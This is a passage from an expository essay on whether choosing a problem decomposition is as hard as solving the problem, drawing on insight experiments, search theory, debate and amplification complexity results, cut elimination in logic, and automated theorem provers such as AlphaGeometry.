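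In another experiment, people memorised three stories for what they thought was a memory test, and only the one about the general was relevant to the radiation problem. When the instructions for the problem said that one of the stories might give a hint, 11 of 12 people solved it. Without that sentence, 3 of 15 did. The two groups remembered the story about equally well, recalling an average of 32 and 34 of its 43 statements, so both had the knowledge they needed. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that the hint helped significantly. Pedone (2001) summarises Gick and Holyoak's experiments by saying that roughly 10% of people solved the problem with no story, 30% with a story but no hint, and another 50% after the hint.

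This is encouraging for factored cognition, because anyone can ask "have you seen anything like this before?" without knowing the solution. But people in the experiment had only three stories to consider, and the experimenters knew that one of them would help. A mathematician searching her memory has many more candidates and doesn't know whether any of them will help. The story also narrowed people's thinking. In the experiment where 76% succeeded, people who had read the general's story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for people who had read no story.

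Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba (1981) told people working on the nine-dot problem that they could draw lines outside the square formed by the dots. Many psychologists had assumed this was the idea people were missing. People did draw such lines, but often still failed. When Weisberg and Alba also supplied the first line of the solution, 62% of people solved the problem. Kershaw and Ohlsson think the hint about leaving the square addresses the wrong obstacle, because people are willing to leave it but reluctant to turn where there is no dot or to let lines cross. They gave 30 students practice in doing both, and 19 then solved a variant of the problem, compared with 11 of 30 without practice.

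The fortress story gives people a complete plan to adapt, whereas telling them they may draw outside the square removes only one of several difficulties in the nine-dot problem. Even people who have solved that problem before may fail to solve it again. In an earlier study by Ormerod and colleagues, 16 of 40 such people failed in two attempts of 30 seconds each. Thirteen of the 16 drew lines outside the square, so they apparently remembered the trick but could not work out how to use it.

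## Is choosing a decomposition as hard as solving the problem?

In the nine-dot problem, some people never found the right idea, and others had it but couldn't turn it into a solution. Computer scientists can compare these two difficulties more exactly by counting the steps it takes to choose how to split a problem and the steps it takes to solve it.

### A split that takes no thought

Some very hard problems are easy to decompose. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, a formula might require that a or b is true, that a and c are not both true, and that b is false or c is true. You can split the question on any variable, say a, by asking whether the requirements can be met with a true and whether they can be met with a false. If either answer is yes, the formula has a solution. Each subquestion has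 one variable fewer, so repeated splitting leads to cases that are easy to check.

Three variables give at most 8 such cases, but 50 give about 10¹⁵, and 300 give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Good solvers skip most cases on many practical formulas, but most computer scientists expect that no method can avoid this kind of growth on every formula.

The same split is far more useful to someone with reliable helpers. Suppose a helper can tell you whether any formula has a solution, but not what the solution is. You set a to true and ask whether the rest of the formula still has a solution. If it does, you keep a true, and otherwise you make it false. Then you do the same for b. You find a complete solution to a 50-variable formula after about 50 questions. Computer scientists call satisfiability self-reducible because you can solve it by asking about smaller versions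 of the same problem. In iterated amplification, the model would be the helper, and the split would be useful only once the model had some way of judging 49-variable formulas, which the split doesn't provide.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved a much more general result of this type in *AI safety via debate*. It covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This class includes satisfiability and perfect play in any board game of limited length. Idealised debate can solve every problem in PSPACE with a judge whose working time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Idealised amplification can solve the same class of problems, because it can use a tree of subquestions whose depth is limited in the same way. But a tree only 50 levels deep, with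 two subquestions at each split, has about 10¹⁵ questions at the bottom.

In Irving and colleagues' example of counting prime numbers, one debater, Alice, says how many primes there are up to some huge number x, and how many there are up to x/2. If her total is wrong, she has miscounted in at least one half, and her opponent Bob says which. She then divides that half in two, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For x = 2¹⁰⁰ this takes about 100 rounds. The judge only has to test one number, but Alice has to know the counts, and finding them takes very roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or 10¹⁵, by the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. Their theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, and they call it an analogy rather than a prediction about real models.

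*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) reduces the judge's work further. It proves that a judge can decide the same problems in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, again assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also limits the debaters. It requires that the debater arguing for the correct answer can win with a strategy that runs within a stated time, so its guarantee applies only where a fast enough strategy exists. None of these results gives a worker in HCH an efficient way to find a good subquestion.

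### The value of three intermediate goals

In 1987 the computer scientist Richard Korf worked out how much a good split can reduce search. If a puzzle has 10 possible moves in every position and its solution is 12 moves long, a solver who tries everything will examine about 10¹² positions. If the solver already knows the positions the solution reaches after moves 3, 6 and 9, four searches, each three moves deep, are enough. Together they examine 4 × 10³ positions, which is 250 million times fewer.

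With b moves per position and a solution d moves long, k evenly spaced intermediate goals cut the search from about bᵈ positions to (k + 1) × b^(d/(k+1)). The saving grows with the length of the solution if the number of goals grows in proportion. For example, with 10 moves per position and a goal every three moves, making the solution three moves longer multiplies the blind search by 1,000 but adds only 1,000 positions to the search with goals. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under certain assumptions, solving a problem at several levels of detail can reduce the search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution.

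One important assumption is that the solver can reach each goal without undoing the previous one. In Rubik's Cube, putting the next piece in place usually means disturbing pieces that were already right. Whether a subgoal helps also depends on the search method. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, gave several simple algorithms the task of crossing a grid, with and without the midpoint as a subgoal. The subgoal saved work for two systematic methods. It slowed down a random walk, which often reaches the far side without passing through the midpoint but now had to go there first.

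Now suppose no friend supplies the three positions, and the solver has M candidate sets of three goals, only one of which works. Checking a set means examining up to 4 × 10³ positions, so checking them all means examining up to M × 4 × 10³. This equals the 10¹² positions of blind search when M is 2.5 × 10⁸. Just 630 plausible positions for each of the three goals would produce that many sets, since 630³ is about 250 million.

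If the solver can recognise each goal separately, she can settle on the first before thinking about the second, and has at most 3 × 630 = 1,890 candidates to check instead of 250 million combinations. At 1,000 positions per candidate, that is about 1.9 million positions. The difficulty of choosing therefore depends largely on whether a partial choice shows any sign of being right. The insight experiments suggest that people sometimes get no such sign until they have nearly finished.

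### When the best split is harder to find than the answer

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) also proved, in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, that choosing a decomposition can be harder than solving the problem. They studied planning problems made up of situations, moves and rewards. A standard method, value iteration, passes over all the situations repeatedly, and information about where the rewards are spreads back a little further on each pass. A planner can speed this up by adding "options", ready-made sequences of moves that act as shortcuts. The researchers looked for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes.

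Finding the fewest shortcuts needed for a planning problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, even when chance plays no part. Solving the planning problem itself is much easier, since the time grows only as a fixed power of the number of situations. The hardness proof uses set cover, a known hard problem in which you must choose the fewest groups from a list of overlapping ones so that everybody is included. It constructs planning problems in which each group corresponds to a possible shortcut that helps exactly the situations in that group. A method that always found the fewest shortcuts could therefore solve set cover too.

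Finding a nearly best set is also hard. Jinnai and colleagues devised an efficient method that comes reasonably close when chance plays no part, but they say it takes more computation than solving the original problem. They recommend it only as a benchmark for methods that need less computation. They also had to restrict which shortcuts the planner could choose from, because otherwise the best choice is a single shortcut containing the complete solution.

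This result concerns the worst case and the best possible set of shortcuts, but a planner usually needs only a fairly good set. The result also assumes that the planner solves one problem and then stops, although Jinnai and colleagues showed that choosing shortcuts remains NP-hard when they have to serve a whole family of problems.

Tree decompositions give a more encouraging example. Take a satisfiability formula with 1,000 variables, and draw a line between any two variables that appear in the same requirement. A tree decomposition sorts the variables into overlapping groups and links the groups in a tree, so that:

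- every requirement fits inside at least one group;
- the groups that contain any given variable are all connected to one another.

The width is the size of the largest group minus one. If the width is three, a solver can go through the groups one at a time, trying at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations in each and passing the results along the tree. With at most 1,000 groups, that makes at most 16,000 combinations. Splitting on one variable at a time could produce about 10³⁰¹ combinations.

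In 1987 Stefan Arnborg, Derek Corneil and Andrzej Proskurowski proved that finding the smallest possible width is NP-hard in general. But in 1996 Hans Bodlaender showed that, for any fixed width, an algorithm can find a decomposition of that width, or establish that there is none, in time proportional to the size of the network. The time rises very steeply with the width, so this mainly helps with networks that have a simple structure. Someone who has found the groups can reuse them, for example to count all the solutions or to solve a different formula that links the same variables.

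Planning researchers have also found ways to split problems that take little computation. Knoblock developed an efficient algorithm that needs only a problem's definition to build simpler versions of it, which it does by dropping some of the conditions. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* introduces a different kind of width for planning, and a blind search whose running time is exponential in that width. Many standard test problems have a small width if the goal is a single fact. When a goal has several parts, the same search can put them into a workable order and then achieve them one by one.

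All these methods look for structure in the problem as stated. On the mutilated chessboard, an efficient way to split up the domino placements would not necessarily lead anyone to think of the colours of the squares.

### Choosing a stop on the way

People often choose sensible subgoals. Correa and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to walk from work to the post office but doesn't know the way. She may find it easier to go first to a café she visits every morning, if she can easily plan the rest of the route from there. She accepts a slightly longer walk in return for less planning. In their theory, people choose a set of subgoals that will serve for many journeys, and weigh the length of those journeys against the effort of planning them.

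The published version of *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* tests this theory. Each of 806 people learned to find their way around one of 30 maps with eight places. After 30 longer journeys and 30 short ones, they said which place they would visit on the way from one point to another. A calculation of planning costs predicted their choices better than two rival theories did, but how often each place lies on the shortest routes between other places predicted them even better.

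However, calculating that predictor requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, so choosing a subgoal for one journey on an eight-place map means solving 28 journeys. The researchers doubt that people do this, and they don't yet know what people do instead. The study also relied mainly on what people said. Their stated subgoals matched the routes they had actually taken 75% of the time, compared with 71% for a random choice among equally short routes.

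Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, propose that people could learn the preference through practice. They trained small neural networks to predict shortest routes on the same 30 maps and on some larger ones. When several routes were equally short, the networks favoured those through the most central places, although they were not told to and each of these routes was equally likely to appear in the training examples. The preference was small but consistent. It also appeared on journeys the networks had not seen and, in one version of the experiment, on new maps. Networks that learned random walks did not develop it.

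On this account, most of the computation needed to choose subgoals happens during learning, and each later choice takes almost none. But the networks learned from many correct solutions, which may not be available for a new kind of problem.

### Tests with language models

Language models make it possible to have one model choose the subquestions and another answer them. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, did this with models that are now several generations old. They used distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The large model was GPT-3.5 and the small one was Vicuna-13B. One test consisted of school mathematics problems, and the other of questions about a passage of text, many of which require some counting or arithmetic:

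| Model that splits | Model that answers | Mathematics score | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Small model, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Small model, trained to split | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Small model, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Small model, trained to answer | 49.0 | 13.4 |

After training, the small model split questions about as well as GPT-3.5 but was still much worse at answering them. Splitting also transferred better than answering. A small model trained to split mathematics problems helped GPT-3.5 reach about 51 on the reading test, while one trained to answer mathematics problems scored 8.

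The reading scores exaggerate the difference, because training made the small model worse at answering. Wu and colleagues noticed that it sometimes answered one of the subquestions instead of the main question. Most of the splits were also easy to see. When GPT-3.5 was asked how many field goals both teams kicked in the first half of a football game, it asked how many each team had kicked and then what the sum was. The words "both teams" strongly suggest this split, though the untrained small model began by asking which teams had played.

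Wu and colleagues suggest that splitting a problem is "easy to distill but difficult to acquire", and compare the difference to that between learning a theorem of physics in class and discovering it from observations. People in the matchstick experiments likewise found tricks much easier to reuse than to discover.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a well-known decomposition at a very large scale. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, work out only one move per call. Each call received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the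 new positions. For every move, the system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes, discarding responses that were too long or badly formatted. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

To see why voting matters so much, suppose that each call goes wrong one time in 1,000, independently of the rest. The chance of a million correct calls in a row is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. If a call is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with it, then the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

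1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this fails about once in a billion moves, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

The run is strong evidence that small, isolated workers can carry out a very long plan, but it wasn't meant to test whether they could think of one. Meyerson and colleagues say they supplied the strategy to separate execution from insight. They consider it a central open question whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that is infeasible to find. In an early trial, they let models propose splits and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. This is a useful starting point, but in multiplication the digits determine a good split.

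Even when the strategy is given, the smallest steps are not always the best. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) repeated the one-move-per-call approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. With 13 pieces in each block, the solution has only 195 moves, but o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, never completed it, even with voting. The model made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If p, the chance that a single vote is right, is 0.4, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with a margin of three votes, and 2% with a margin of ten.

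When the calls disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves ahead instead of one, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. The success rate rose from 0% to 76%. The difficult moves also differed from model to model, and nobody could have predicted them from the puzzle's rules alone, so a decomposition that suits one model may not suit another.

In both puzzles, choosing a decomposition was easier than carrying it out. Pushkin and Abbé cite Shojaee and colleagues, who found in 2025 that giving models a complete strategy for such puzzles barely improved their results. They also cite a reply by Opus and Lawsen, who reported that the same models could write a program that produces the whole solution. The models could produce the method but made mistakes when carrying it out step by step.

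### Where the cost goes

Much of this variety has a short explanation. Let S be the effort needed to solve a problem by the easiest available method, C the effort needed to choose a decomposition, and A the effort needed to answer its subquestions and combine the answers. Choosing a decomposition and then using it is one way to solve the problem, so it takes at least as much effort as the easiest method. Therefore C + A ≥ S, which means C ≥ S − A.

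In Korf's example, A is 4 × 10³. If the puzzle really had no method cheaper than 10¹² steps, then nobody could find the three goals for less than about 10¹² steps either. Otherwise they could find the goals, do the four short searches, and beat the cheapest method. In the other direction, anyone who has solved the puzzle can read three good goals off the solution, so finding them never needs to cost much more than solving it. **Choosing is therefore about as hard as solving when the problem is a one-off and a good split leaves only easy subquestions.**

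**Choosing a decomposition can be much easier than solving the problem when most of the work remains in the subquestions**, as in the Towers of Hanoi, or when the choice can be reused from earlier work. If finding a set of goals takes 10¹² steps and those goals then serve 1,000 similar puzzles, the total is barely more than 10¹² steps, whereas solving all 1,000 blindly would take 10¹⁵. Simon's series of similar tasks is an example of such reuse.

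**Choosing a decomposition can be harder than solving the problem when the decomposition has to do more than lead to a solution.** Jinnai and colleagues, for example, required the fewest possible shortcuts. A supervisor might require steps that a person can follow, and someone who has found an answer by brute force may still have to look for such steps. A mathematician who has a proof may want a much shorter one, which could depend on a lemma that the long proof never uses. Deciding how long to look for a better decomposition also takes time that could be spent solving the problem.

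The argument sets a minimum for the total work but doesn't determine who does it or when. If 250 million workers in an HCH tree each tested one set of three goals, they could finish in the time it takes to examine 4,000 positions, though together they would still examine 10¹². A new research problem may have no earlier solutions to learn from and no list of candidates to share out, in which case the workers must first identify the candidates.

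## Why do proofs need lemmas and constructions that the theorem does not mention?

Even in school geometry, the step that makes a proof work can bring in an object that is missing from the theorem. Take the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Call the triangle ABC, with AB = AC:

1. **Let M be the midpoint of BC, and draw the line AM.**
2. In the triangles ABM and ACM, AB = AC by assumption, BM = CM because M is the midpoint, and AM belongs to both.
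3. Two triangles whose three sides match also have matching angles.
4. So the angle at B equals the angle at C.

The theorem concerns three points, but the first step of the proof adds a fourth, M, after which the rest is routine. Mathematicians call such an addition an auxiliary construction.

Euclid couldn't have given this proof, because he used the theorem to prove the fact in step 3. He instead extended the two equal sides beyond the base and added points there. A proof attributed to Pappus of Alexandria needs no extra points. It compares the triangle with its mirror image, which has the same two sides and the same angle between them. So the theorem doesn't strictly need a construction, but its statement doesn't suggest treating one triangle as two.

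### Foreign ideas

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce divided all deductive reasoning into two kinds, according to whether it needs a step like the first one. In corollarial reasoning, a diagram of the assumptions already shows the conclusion. For example, applying the theorem above twice shows that a triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles. In theorematic reasoning, you first have to add something to the diagram. *Wittgenstein, Peirce, and paradoxes of mathematical proof* (2022) quotes Peirce's description of this as introducing a "foreign idea", using it, and reaching a conclusion from which it has disappeared. The colours on the mutilated chessboard are a foreign idea, and so are the elliptic curves and modular forms in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about whole numbers.

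The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka rediscovered a version of the distinction in the 1970s and gave it a logical form. In his version, the key step introduces new objects, so the proof involves more of them at once than the theorem does. Quantifiers are phrases such as "for every point" and "there is a point", and Hintikka measured the depth of a proof by counting the new layers of quantifiers it needs.

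This measure misses some cases. Randall Dipert pointed out that foreign ideas also occur in logic without quantifiers, where a proof may bring in new letters or combinations of letters rather than new objects. Later measures count other things, such as how deeply a proof nests its temporary assumptions, but they all depend on the chosen system of rules. The division is also a matter of degree. Elementary Euclidean geometry has a mechanical procedure that settles every question, so in principle nobody needs to think of a midpoint. The procedure is generally far too slow to use, though.

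### Proofs without lemmas

A lemma is a statement that someone proves in order to prove another. Logicians can say exactly what lemmas add by using a rule called cut. Suppose that A follows from some assumptions, and that B follows from A and some further assumptions. The rule lets us conclude that B follows from all the assumptions combined. A is the lemma, and it has been cut out of the result. Anyone who proves a lemma and later cites it is using this rule.

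In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary logic does not need the cut rule. His cut-elimination theorem gives a mechanical method for turning any proof with cuts into one without them. In *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, Carbone and Semmes recommend telling mathematicians that they can do without lemmas and watching how they react.

In a proof without cuts, the rules only build formulas up, so every formula in the proof is part of the statement at the end. For example, a cut-free proof of "if p and q, then q or r" can use only six formulas: p, q, r, "p and q", "q or r", and the whole statement. Someone looking for the proof therefore has very little to choose from. With cut, they could try any formula as a lemma, including formulas about a letter s that isn't in the statement.

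Quantifiers complicate this. If an axiom says that every two points have a midpoint, then the midpoint of any particular pair counts as a part of that axiom, and so does the midpoint of two midpoints. If we start with the corners of a triangle and repeatedly add the midpoint of every pair, we get three new points, then nine more, then thirty more, without end. Gentzen's method therefore removes lemmas but not constructions, and an automated prover that works without lemmas still has to choose among infinitely many points.

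### What lemmas save

Cut elimination works mainly by copying. If a proof cites a lemma in two places, the cut-free version has to repeat the lemma's proof in both. For a chain of 30 lemmas, each of which uses the previous one twice, the cut-free version contains more than 500 million copies of the first lemma's proof.

Even for simple statements without quantifiers, proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. One example is the pigeonhole principle, by which putting eleven balls into ten boxes leaves at least two in some box. Carbone and Semmes report that when the principle is written using only true-or-false statements about which ball is in which box, the length of proofs with lemmas grows as a fixed power of the number of boxes, while the length of proofs without them grows exponentially.

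The increase can be much larger when proofs involve quantifiers. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed that it can be non-elementary, meaning that it eventually outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ. *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* (Orevkov, 1979) gives a formula that has a proof of at most 253 lines if cuts are allowed. Resolution, a standard method in automated provers that permits only simple lemmas, needs at least 10¹⁹²⁰⁰ lines to prove it. *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) later linked the height of the tower closely to how deeply the formulas in the original proof are nested.

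Carbone and Semmes describe an example by Robert Solovay that shows how a lemma can shorten a proof so much. A number is feasible if you can show that you can reach it from 0 by adding one and by adding or multiplying feasible numbers. The goal is to show that a tower of seven twos is feasible, meaning 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, with seven twos in all. The quickest direct way is repeated squaring, which takes about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ multiplications, a number with 19,729 digits.

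The short proof defines a series of levels:

- A number x is on level 1 if raising any feasible number to the power x gives a feasible number.
- A number x is on level 2 if raising any level-1 number to the power x gives a level-1 number. Each further level uses the one before it in the same way.
- The number 2 is on every level, because squaring is only a multiplication and each level allows multiplication.
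- If a number x is on one level, then 2ˣ is on the level below. So 2 is on level 6, 4 is on level 5, 16 is on level 4, and 65,536 is on level 3. Three more steps reach the tower of seven twos, which is therefore feasible.

Each additional two in the tower adds only a fixed number of lines, although the definitions roughly double in length from one level to the next when written out in full. The original task does not mention levels, so someone who could use only parts of the statement would have to do the multiplications.

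Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, quotes a similar example from the logician Harvey Friedman. The proof takes about ten pages of normal mathematical text with lemmas, but would not fit in the solar system without them. Cut-free proofs, which do not use lemmas, "hardly appear in real mathematics", according to *The problem of Pi_2-cut-introduction* (2016), though automated provers produce many of them.

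### When the missing step is a definition

Sometimes even unlimited lemmas are no use unless you can also define something new. In 1987 the logician George Boolos published an inference with five premises. Three of them describe a function f on the positive whole numbers:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The other two premises are that 1 has some property D, and that whenever x has D, so does x + 1. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

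It is obvious to a human reader that f(5, 5) has D, because it is a positive whole number and every positive whole number has D. But f grows extraordinarily fast. f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, f(3, x) is a tower of x twos, and f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. First-order logic has quantifiers that range over objects but not over collections or properties of them. Boolos proved that in a standard first-order system, even with lemmas allowed, any derivation of this conclusion contains at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is more than any physical device could write down.

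The obvious argument avoids this problem by using an idea that isn't in the premises, the collection N of all numbers you can reach from 1 by adding one. Second-order logic can define N because it also has quantifiers over collections. The proof shows that applying f to two members of N always gives another member. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too, and so it has D, as everything in N does. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) divides the argument into four definitions and fourteen lemmas, and a proof assistant quickly verified each lemma by itself. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) got automated tools to prove the whole theorem after people had supplied only one or two definitions, so in this case, at least, only finding the definitions required a person.

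A few theorems also need a new principle. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a strengthened version of Ramsey's theorem, a result about colouring networks, that nobody can prove or refute from the usual first-order axioms of arithmetic. It can be proved from the axioms of set theory, but no way of breaking it into lemmas will give a proof from the arithmetical axioms alone.

Boolos's collection N is an idea that most readers already have. The philosopher Imre Lakatos was interested in how mathematicians arrive at concepts that nobody has yet. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), he imagines a class discussing Euler's conjecture that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

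For the proof, the teacher imagines the polyhedron as hollow and made of rubber, removes one face, and stretches the rest flat. The total for the flat network should now be 1. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle, which doesn't change the total because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Finally, the teacher removes triangles one at a time, in an order that also keeps the total the same, until one triangle remains, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

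Then the students produce counterexamples. For a picture frame, V − E + F is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, not 2. One student wants to redefine "polyhedron" to exclude the frame, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. A better response is to ask which step of the proof fails. The frame can't be stretched flat after a face is removed, because it has a hole through the middle. So the class restricts the theorem to polyhedra that can be stretched flat in this way, and calls them simple.

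A small cube sitting on the middle of a larger one passes that test but gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This time the proof fails at the step that draws diagonals. The top of the larger cube is now a ring, and a diagonal from its inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two, so the diagonal adds an edge without adding a face. The theorem therefore needs another condition, on the faces.

Lakatos called concepts like these proof-generated. The original conjecture gave little reason to ask whether a polyhedron can be stretched flat. That question came from a flawed proof and a counterexample to it. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes his later advice to look for the new concept in the proofs of other theorems, where it may turn out to be of basic importance. Lakatos invented the classroom and tidied the history to fit it, so the dialogue is better evidence that concepts can arise this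 way than that they usually do.

### Handing a lemma to someone else

A lemma is a subquestion. To settle whether B follows from the assumptions, the cut rule lets you ask two smaller questions, whether A follows from the assumptions and whether B follows from the assumptions together with A. Different workers can answer these without communicating, and a checker can verify each proof separately. In Solovay's example, the worker who shows that 2 is on level 6 doesn't need to know about the tower of twos.

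In logic with quantifiers, no program can narrow the candidates for A to a finite list for every statement. Suppose a program could read any statement and print a finite list of formulas guaranteed to contain everything needed for some proof of it, if it has a proof. A finite list of formulas allows only finitely many lines, so the program could work out every line that is provable using the list and check whether the statement is among them. It could then decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for logic with quantifiers. Carbone and Semmes use the same reasoning to explain why the parts of a statement don't determine its cut-free proofs.

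So **no general method can take a theorem and produce a finite list guaranteed to contain the lemmas and constructions it needs**. Every proved theorem does have a finite list that works, and a machine that tries all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one. But an alphabet of ten symbols already gives 10²⁰ strings of length twenty. Although most of these are gibberish, the definitions in a serious proof are usually much longer than twenty symbols.

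For factored cognition, the worst policy would be to let workers ask only about parts of the question they received. Subquestions would then be easy to choose, but the tree could become as large as a cut-free proof. Workers need the freedom to ask about things the question does not mention, such as a midpoint or a level, and they will often choose badly. A counterexample may expose a false lemma, but a true, useless one is harder to rule out, because the worker trying to derive B from it keeps failing, as she might with a good lemma if the proof is hard.

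## How do automated provers find missing lemmas and constructions?

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, divides the work of a geometry proof between two programs. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of deduction to the known facts about a figure until the rules yield nothing new. It can't add new points, so a language model suggests them. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a triangle in which AB = AC. The engine deduces what it can and gets stuck. The model suggests the midpoint of BC, and the engine then finishes the proof. On harder problems, the programs alternate until the engine proves the theorem or they reach a limit on the number of turns.

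The researchers tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure, with 48 hours per problem | 10 |
| The engine alone | 14 |
| The engine, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The engine, with points chosen by rules that people wrote | 18 |
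| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

Wu's method could in principle solve all 30 problems, but it is usually too slow. The systems in the other four rows use the same engine, so their results differ only because of the choice of points. An average gold medallist would solve about 26.

### Making the proof before the theorem

To learn which points to suggest, a model needs many examples of proofs that add points, and people had written very few in a form that a program could read. Trinh and colleagues therefore had a program make them:

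1. Draw a random figure. For example, take a triangle ABC, draw the perpendicular from B to the opposite side, meeting it at D, and the perpendicular from C, meeting its opposite side at E. Call the point where these two lines cross H.
2. Let the engine deduce everything it can. One of the facts it finds is that the line AH is perpendicular to BC.
3. Trace that fact backwards to find every point and every earlier fact that its proof used.
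4. Compare the proof with the statement. The statement needs only A, B, C and H, but the proof also uses D and E, so these are auxiliary points.
5. Train the model to produce D and E when it sees only the statement.

The program started from nearly a billion random sets of assumptions and produced more than 100 million different theorems, about 9% of which needed auxiliary points. The auxiliary points D and E were already in the figure before anyone knew what they would help to prove, so nobody had to think of them. Similarly, you can easily set someone the problem of factoring 8051 by first multiplying 83 by 97.

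Harth worried that the workers in HCH could not think of a good way to split a question if they lacked the right cognitive primitives. AlphaGeometry learned something like a primitive for adding points without studying any human proofs. However, this training method needs an engine that can quickly derive interesting consequences from random premises, which geometry has but many other fields lack.

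### Most suggestions are wrong

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 geometry problems set at the Olympiad from 2000 to 2024. The original AlphaGeometry solved 27, and an average gold medallist would solve about 41. AlphaGeometry2's new engine solved 16 on its own.

The other 26 problems needed extra points. The system solved 2 of them when the model could make only its most likely suggestion, and 9 when it could make 32 varied suggestions. To solve the rest, the system had to search through sequences of suggestions, each building on the results of earlier ones. The model is therefore better at producing a list worth trying than at ranking the right suggestion first. A faster engine made it practical to test long lists. On 25 problems that the engine could not solve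 alone, the average time it took to exhaust its deductions fell from about 20 minutes to under four seconds.

AlphaGeometry2 also keeps some results of failed attempts. If the engine proves a fact about the original figure while testing a useless point, it stores the fact where all the other searches can use it. For each suggestion, the model's input also includes the facts the engine has proved, those it could prove if it assumed the theorem, and those that appear true from measuring the diagram.

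Some of the added points restate the problem. Suppose lines a and b cross at X, and you want to show that X lies on a certain circle. The model can add a point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine can prove that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ are the same point, because two different lines cross only once. This can be much easier than the original task, because X′ is already on the circle and the engine can use facts about angles in a circle.

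A language model may not be necessary. The system in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) chooses from midpoints, reflections, intersections and the feet of perpendiculars. It gives priority to points that also lie on another line or circle in the figure, which it can check by measurement, and it adds some random points. A survey, *AI for Mathematics* (2026), also places it at gold-medal level. The score of 18 for hand-written rules in the AlphaGeometry comparison understated what simple rules can do, because those rules were much more rigid. One, for example, added a particular midpoint whenever two others were present.

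Geometry is unusually well suited to this kind of search. There are only a few standard ways to add a point, the engine can test each one in seconds, and a coincidence in the diagram gives an early sign that a point may be useful. A similar sign made the intermediate goals in Korf's puzzle far easier to find. The designers also chose in advance what could count as a construction. Two of the problems that AlphaGeometry2 attempted but failed to solve involve techniques its engine lacked, such as inversion, which turns a figure inside out around a circle.

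### Provers that write down lemmas

Most of mathematics has no such short list of things to add. Many provers instead propose lemmas and write them in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a system from ByteDance that states and proves lemmas before using them in the main proof, which is a practical use of the cut rule. A toy example proves 1 + 2 = 3 from two lemmas, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3. Because each lemma is separate, the system can track which ones still need proofs and combine lemmas from different attempts.

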